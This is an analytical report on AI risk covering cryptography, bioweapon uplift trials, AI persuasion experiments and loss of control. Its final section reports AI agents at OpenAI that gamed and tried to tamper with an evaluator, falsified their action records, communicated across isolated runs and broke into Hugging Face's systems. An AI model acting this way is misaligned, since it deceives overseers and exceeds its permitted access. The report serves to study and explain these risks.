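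Everyone involved agrees that the remedy is to move to the new standards sooner. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the move immediately. In its advisory, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces in part, the agency added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to do so by the first half of 2027.

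They disagree about whether the research should continue in the meantime. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. By VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was publicly disputing the reports of a requested pause.

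Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings and closer work with security agencies, but she opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and she sees no reason to think that new mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

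Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument with approval, and their statement announces no pause. But they have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These restrictions are sensible while the old systems remain in use, but they prevent the wider research community from examining the results. Goldwasser credits such open scrutiny with much of cryptography's strength.

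The case for a pause is stronger for encryption than for a browser. Mozilla can repair a flaw in days or weeks, while replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and no later repair protects messages that an adversary has already copied. A stolen discovery could therefore do damage for a long time. But if rivals are only months from finding the same weaknesses, a pause would mostly keep defenders from learning about them in time. The companies and the NSA may have some idea how close those rivals are, but none has published evidence that would let others judge.

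## Biological and chemical weapons: agreement on severity, uncertainty about how much AI helps

Few people dispute how bad a successful biological or chemical attack could be, since a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released. Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is and how much an AI system would contribute to it. People who assess cyber risk can count software flaws and study real intrusions, but those who assess biological and chemical weapons have much less real-world evidence, so they rely on tests and on experiments with harmless substitutes.

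### What AI might add

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose models help mainly with knowledge. They gather scattered information, fit it to the user's situation and suggest why an attempt failed. They can also pass on some of the tacit knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Much of the information is already on the internet, so the concern is that AI makes it faster to find and easier to use.

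Specialised biological models can also propose new proteins and other molecules. These designs often fail in practice, so someone still has to make and test them.

Some experts think the remaining obstacles would stop most novices, who would have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and then carry out complex procedures. Others worry more about people who already have training, because they are closer to succeeding even though they need less help.

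### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful task with an AI system than with other available resources, usually an internet search. If 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 20 in 100 succeed with AI, the success rate has doubled, or risen by ten percentage points. The doubling sounds more alarming, so it helps to know both figures.

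The easiest way to test a model is to give it exam questions and compare its score with that of experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The test doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice, who may not know what to ask it or notice when an answer is wrong.

Controlled trials test people instead. Researchers give one group AI and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. They can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills. Bengio and colleagues warn that even with such tasks, running or publishing a study on weapons development could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties.

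### Large gains on a computer, small ones in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 reached very different results. In one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices were given difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. The study's headline figure, 4.16 times, is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who worked without it. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

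The sample was small, and a few participants found questions from two of the tests online. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. This is weak evidence about the newest protections, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with its stronger safeguards.

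The other study took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups worked for eight weeks without a teacher on harmless tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. One group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

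AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

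So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain them.

In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, gives reason not to lower them too far. The original team had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing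 the right materials for one task, but only 12 of them completed it, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, partly because the models had given them bad advice. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible but untested. Even with suitable materials and the right method, 17 of the 29 failed.

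Researchers also disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that some misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives them some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

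### What "cannot rule out" means

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the overall risk. They thought controlled studies and new tests suggested that AI helps substantially more than the internet does, but they wanted larger studies to confirm this. They stopped collecting evidence before either of the February studies appeared.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says much less on this subject. Under a warning of possible "catastrophic outcomes", it lists biotechnology among the fields in which advanced AI may allow novices to do harm. It also mentions possible help with biological threats at the end of a passage on cyberattacks. It does not estimate how much AI would help.

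Developers have added safeguards to new models as a precaution, without conclusive evidence of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below that threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added precautions to new models that year. OpenAI cited a lack of "definitive evidence", and Google DeepMind acted on an early warning from its tests.

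These decisions treat a model as risky until it is shown to be safe. The claim that a model might give meaningful help is much weaker than the claim that it does, and it can become true because the tests have stopped being informative. METR explains that developers used to rely on models scoring below experts as evidence of low risk. Developers lost that evidence once models outscored the experts, but the higher scores did not show that a novice could build a weapon. The laboratory trial does not settle the question either, because its range of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances and with AI more than doubling them.

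It is still reasonable to act on the weaker claim when the possible harm is very large and the protection takes time to build. METR estimates that the recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Trials are also slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

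In June 2026, Anthropic went beyond "cannot rule out" and wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treated the model as able to help with known types of weapon. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new types, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic described the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons as limited. The statement about Mythos 5 is the developer's own judgement, and it concerns well-resourced groups, whom the trials with novices did not test.

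Some evidence also comes from real use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which the company disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that Anthropic found worrying. Anthropic blocked them. The cases show that trained people ask for such help, but not that any of them meant to build a weapon.

### Where to put the barrier

Some proposals restrict the general-purpose models. Anthropic runs separate filters that scan questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related help. It also watches for users who get past the filters and pays outsiders who find ways to do so. A company that hosts its own model can tighten such controls later if a trial finds more danger than expected.

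Restricting answers about biology also affects honest users, because much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop medicines and vaccines. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions makes the system switch to a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That would be risky, because a medical researcher wrongly flagged as an attacker would get false information for legitimate work.

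Filters also do little about open-weight models, since users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. METR's proposal to check risks with a trial every six months or so assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. Restrictions on hosted models are therefore most useful while open models remain clearly less capable.

Another option is to control specialised biological tools and the data used to train them. These tools are AI models trained on biological data to identify or design molecules and organisms. Researchers have used one to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were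 fully open source.

Some developers limit access to their tools or leave data on dangerous pathogens out of training. Leaving out data may not be enough for an open model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a person with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to undo this safeguard. Supporters of open tools also have a strong case, because the same tools help researchers to predict how pathogens behave and to design treatments. Strict controls would slow that work and could not recall copies that people already have.

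A third approach is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders so that they don't supply material for a weapon. This works whether the customer used a restricted model, an open one or no AI at all, so it is useful even while the dispute over uplift remains unsettled. However, it covers only orders placed with companies that screen, and it does not address chemical weapons. Gounder also points to gaps in both DNA screening and US federal rules on risky research.

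*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that many scientists consider existing measures sufficient. This view is more plausible for attackers who lack materials and skill than for those who have both. Better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and broadly effective antiviral drugs would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if AI adds little to the threat.

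Controls on information and materials would do little against a government. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

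## Disinformation and manipulation: measured persuasion, uncertain effects on society

Persuasion is easier to study than weapons development because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they talk to a chatbot. Researchers have run many such experiments, which leave little doubt that AI systems can change people's opinions. It is much less clear whether AI has changed the result of an election or made it harder for a society to agree on facts.

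### Four problems under one name

"AI disinformation" can refer to four problems. A chatbot may invent a fact by accident. A government or political group may use AI in an influence campaign, such as by filling social media with posts from people who don't exist. A chatbot may persuade someone in a private conversation with arguments tailored to them. People may also gradually lose any shared basis for judging what is true, even if no single falsehood does much damage.

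Bengio and colleagues classify accidental falsehoods as malfunctions and discuss them separately from influence campaigns and persuasion, which they treat together. They define manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion relies on honest arguments. They add that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. They mention the loss of shared trust only briefly.

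The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes that loss one of its eight main findings and describes three forms of it. "Epistemic erosion" is the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. "Synthetic consensus" is AI-generated content that imitates broad public agreement. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage dishonest people gain from the mere existence of deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations of real people). For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake without anyone having to make a deepfake, so counting deepfakes cannot measure this effect.

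The panel emphasises epistemic erosion most but has the least evidence for it. Its source for this problem is a law article from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The panel concedes that how individual conversations affect society "remains poorly understood".

### How much a conversation changes people's minds

The panel's best-known figures on persuasion are that post-training (training done after a model's initial training) can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that prompting can add 27%. Both come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers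 compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points, and those told to argue with facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, or 27% more. A small open model's effect rose by roughly 50%, from about 6 to 9 points, when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. The same technique added only about 0.6 points, on average, to the effect of leading commercial models.

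The two gains come from separate comparisons and can't simply be summed, though the panel implies they can by writing that prompting can add "a further 27%". Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average.

Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added about 0.4 points, much less than many people had feared. This fits two earlier results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages from GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger UK study,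 however, found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The effect of personalisation isn't fully settled either, since Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which it added about 3 points.

AI seems to persuade through the quantity of information it provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which compared AI with elite debaters and professional fundraisers. AI beat the debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for them. After the researchers coached the debaters, AI lost its advantage over them when it had to write short messages at human speed. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. AI was also more than three times as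 effective as the fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The evidence that AI can persuade has become stronger since February, when Bengio and colleagues found it at least as persuasive as non-experts.

### Accuracy and duration

Many of the claims AI models use to persuade people are false. The UN panel reports that raters judged 15–40% of claims from optimised models to be likely misinformation. It cites a commentary in *Science* and an election study by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* for this range. The UK figures are similar. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI system and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 19% of all claims as inaccurate, and 29.7% in the most persuasive conditions. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, its share of accurate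 claims fell from 78% to 62%.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, neither the UK study nor the one by Lin and colleagues shows that lies persuade better than the truth. The problem is that false claims work about as well as true ones and people seldom notice them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense of having been lied to.

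The effects fade over months. In the UK study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited five to ten months and found that the AI's initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

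### From opinions to votes

The UN panel also writes that one optimised model moved "opposition voters" by up to 25 points. The closest figure in the UK study is 26.5 points, the best combination's estimated effect on people who initially disagreed with a political statement. That figure measures their agreement with the statement, not how they would vote.

Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI system changes people's support for election candidates. According to Scientific American, Americans who talked to an AI system arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved a couple of points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear, as Nature Asia notes, whether the results would carry over to real politics.

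David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements, but a direct comparison doesn't support this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Comparing the two within one experiment is the fairer test, though this experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken.

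*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the most realistic test so far. Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The third used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The secret persuasion had little effect. One likely reason is that conversations with chatbots rarely turn to economic policy. The result is reassuring about this kind of everyday use, but it concerns one type of issue, and the experiment did not test a campaign that seeks people out.

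### What happened in recent elections

In 2024, more than 70 countries with about half the world's population held or had scheduled national elections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In New Hampshire, automated calls used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary. US regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of all criminal charges.

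Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference. Test accounts on a social media platform had reportedly received several times more content supporting one candidate than supporting a rival, though the platform disputed this. The case is at least as much about how an algorithm distributed content as about whether AI wrote it.

These cases show that people have used AI to interfere in elections, but not how many votes this changed. The panel writes in one passage that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but acknowledges in its case study that experts dispute how much AI had to do with them. The more cautious account fits the evidence better. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that people widely shared the output of AI-powered influence campaigns, and they cite an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on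 social media was AI-generated. Neither assessment gives a measured effect on votes for any election from 2024 onwards.

### Why a real effect may still be small

A large effect in an experiment can become a small one in an election. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, and a campaign has such conversations with 2% of voters. Average opinion then moves by 0.2 points. If the effect fades as much as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 0.03 points will remain several months later. Many of the people who moved would still vote as before, since someone whose support for a candidate falls from 80 to 70 still supports that candidate. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, which would cancel out some of the effect.

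The hardest part for a campaign is reaching voters and holding their attention. Researchers avoided this problem in these experiments by paying volunteers to take part. Outside a study, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Opponents can also make an AI less persuasive by calling it biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans. Telling some of them that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its effect on their beliefs by 28%.

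But the lack of field evidence doesn't prove that elections are safe. A shift of 0.2 points can decide a very close election, and a campaign that reaches people in the final week doesn't need its effect to last ten months. Pollsters could hardly detect such a small shift, let alone trace it to AI. People who run influence campaigns try to hide them, and ethical rules limit how realistically researchers can imitate them. AI agents may also make it cheaper to reach people, by joining online communities and faking agreement among their members.

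Persuasion experiments would not detect some forms of influence. The fake Biden calls were meant to keep people at home, not to change their opinions. The UN panel also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. A government can therefore influence chatbot answers through the text that models learn from, even if nobody runs a campaign and the chatbot's developer doesn't intend it.

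### Rules for content or rules for systems

One response is to label or remove false and AI-generated content, but the evidence for labels is weak. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warnings on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, so viewers still missed most of them. Labelling text as AI-generated hasn't made it less persuasive. Skilled users can remove watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI output. Labels also don't help victims of sexual deepfakes, which do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

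The UN panel argues for moving from content moderation to "system architecture", meaning rules on how companies design systems that target people and amplify material. It calls this the most urgent change needed in governance, which comes close to recommending a policy. The panel reasons that design decisions cause most of the harm, and that regulators who judge individual posts will always fall behind systems that can mass-produce them. Algorithms that maximise engagement also favour polarising and emotional content.

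The experiments support only part of this argument. Developers' choices clearly affect how persuasive and how accurate a model is. But personalisation added little, so the case for rules on targeting is weaker than the case for rules on amplification, which determines how many people see a message. Rules on large companies would also miss people who run their own models, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

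Both approaches raise concerns about freedom of expression. To remove falsehoods, someone has to decide what is false, and a government with that power can use it against its critics. Restricting persuasive AI could also suppress legitimate argument. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effects lasted at least two months. A rule against changing people's deeply held beliefs would have prevented those conversations too.

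Supporters of system rules can reply that these rules leave people free to say what they like and only limit how a company spreads it. The UN panel adds that freedom of thought and the ability to form one's own opinions are also human rights, which hidden manipulation can violate. This is a good answer to the charge of censoring individual posts, but amplification affects who gets heard, and a government could write rules on it that disadvantage its opponents. The reply is most convincing for rules that apply regardless of viewpoint, such as requiring platforms to give independent researchers data on what their algorithms promote.

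Requiring chatbots to disclose who instructed them to persuade, and of what, would also restrict speech very little. It might reduce their influence more than a label that only identifies the speaker as a machine, since the warning about political bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did weaken ChatGPT's influence. But participants in the election study by Lin and colleagues knew what the AI was trying to do and still moved towards its candidate. The bias warning also made people less willing to accept accurate information, because ChatGPT was correcting false beliefs.

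## Loss of control: from a contested possibility to an investigated incident

Loss of control can begin when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and it becomes serious when they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Unlike most of the dangers discussed so far, it does not require a person who wants to attack or mislead someone. For years experts argued about it mainly as a problem of future systems. Since July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, experts have also argued about a real case.

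### Misalignment, control and the three conditions

Misalignment is a conflict between an AI system's goals or behaviour and what its developers or users intend, and it is often mundane. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists bias and flattery as alignment problems alongside deception. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan is misaligned in this sense, but nobody has lost control of it, because the user can close the program. People can also passively cede control, which the research agenda in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers along with systems that actively undermine it.

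Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts the EU's wording, under which losing reliable control of a model is enough, with the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, which also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The EU wording also lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. An agent that defied its operators for three days before they shut it down could count as a loss of control under the EU wording, but not under the stricter definition. The UN panel's definition is close to the EU's.

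The panel traces the risk to three conditions occurring together: misaligned goals, sufficient capability and a permissive environment. A misaligned goal directs the system towards something its developers do not want. Capability determines whether the system can achieve that goal, for instance by finding flaws in software or hiding what it does. The environment includes the passwords and internet access the system has been given, the other agents it can reach, and how closely people monitor it. If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one would prevent the harm. Much of the argument about the 2026 incident concerns which condition to remove.

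### How the wording changed

In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* called loss of control hypothetical because no general-purpose system at the time exhibited it. The report described the likelihood of extreme failures as highly contentious. Some researchers saw little progress towards the kind of system that others feared. The report added that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems would not necessarily be catastrophic.

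The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. The report still called loss of control "hypothetical". It would require future systems to have capabilities well beyond those of existing ones and to use them to undermine human control, either because someone designed them to or because of a technical fault. The report noted modest progress towards such capabilities since the interim edition. It found broad consensus that existing systems could not pose the risk, but wide disagreement about how likely it was over the next several years.

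In June 2025, the *Singapore Consensus* reported that some systems had used limited abilities of this kind against their developers' wishes in certain scenarios, but that these abilities were still insufficient for a real loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues repeated that judgement in February 2026, but added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that a dangerous capability could go undetected before release, because models had become better at recognising and gaming tests. This warning weakens the judgement, which depends on such tests.

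That month, in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio said the growing autonomy of agents was the change since 2025 that most deserved attention. He said agents would work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, and that they had begun to interact with one another, which he called "a bit concerning".

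In the executive summary of its July 2026 report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist, and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. In laboratory tests, systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The summary does not cite the limits of current systems as reassurance. Elsewhere in the report, the panel describes a feedback loop in which developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress towards systems that are harder to control. The evidence on AI's research ability was more mixed. On one benchmark, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on tasks of eight hours. The panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows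 significantly" as people give systems more agency, but it gives no starting level from which to judge the size of the risk.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the incident at OpenAI. On the brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel ranks the incident among the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people might lose control of AI. In the accompanying press release, the panel adds that halting the incident does not show that people can reliably control agents even today.

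This is compatible with the February judgement because the two define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues meant that systems could not yet escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel means that people cannot count on directing and stopping agents whenever they need to. Part of the apparent escalation between February and September therefore comes from the panel's wider definition, and the rest comes from new evidence.

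### What the agents did

The events began in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. According to the panel, between May and July 2026 agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps.

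The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on 7–13 July and used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning text. They also had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

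OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known flaws in software. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which was a fault in the test. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

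Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They held back from using this method because they had inferred from a published paper on the benchmark that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get past this scorer, though METR's understanding is that OpenAI did not run such a check.

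The agents divided up this work. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others collected information for the rest in ways likely to ruin their own chance of passing. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find details of how the scorer worked. METR concluded that finding these details mattered more to them than stealing answers. In their reasoning text, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and gave the benefit to the group as a reason for joining anyway.

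Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those that METR found were small and obvious trials. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer. This is less sinister than a plot against their operators, but a falsified record can also mislead a human reader.

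The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at the same moment. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### What remains unknown

METR could not establish why so many runs ended together, or whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their aim. It did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The damage to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, outside the dates OpenAI had set for the investigation.

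METR also could not run its own tests on the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Both companies have disclosed the break-in, so it is well established, but the evidence about the agents' aims is weaker. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR did not catch any of the AI readers lying, but could not rule it out.

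METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact confidential information. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that in some judgement calls while drafting, it took into account its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A public body with the power to demand evidence would not face that trade-off.

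### What the panel infers, and what it leaves open

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. It is more concerned about training, because it finds that current methods can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide their actions.

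The panel explains this partly through reward hacking and reward tampering. Developers train a model by rewarding it for results they can score, such as passing a test. In reward hacking, the model gets a high score without doing the intended work, and training may reinforce the shortcut. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the scoring process itself. The agents at OpenAI engaged in reward hacking and attempted reward tampering. As models become more capable, they get better at finding such shortcuts and hiding their use.

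METR's findings support the panel's description of the behaviour, but they cannot establish its cause, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of it. The panel relies on company disclosures and other research for its wider claim that training can produce misaligned goals. Cases of reward hacking support this claim well, but it is less certain how much of this incident the claim explains.

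The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In passages of the brief that Tucker and colleagues quote, it notes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Individual experts offer figures, but the panel adopts none of them. It is reasonable for the panel not to take comfort from this uncertainty, since an incident that people managed to stop is weak evidence either way about more capable agents.

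The incident did not meet the stricter definition of loss of control, because people regained control. It is debatable whether it met the panel's own definition. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days, but the evidence does not show that it tried to stop them and could not. The panel's press release says the risk factors for loss of control came together, which is a more cautious claim than saying control was lost.

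### The objection: corporate conduct, not misalignment

In October, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had chosen the wrong case and then misread it. They say that by starting with this incident, the panel presumed that agents pose a new kind of risk that needs new technical solutions. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. In their view, the panel's choice distracts from the ordinary questions of which company built and deployed the system and what incentives it had to be careful.

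They also deny that the system malfunctioned. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left some of them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They add that AI companies benefit from presenting poor testing as startling machine behaviour, because this makes their products look more powerful.

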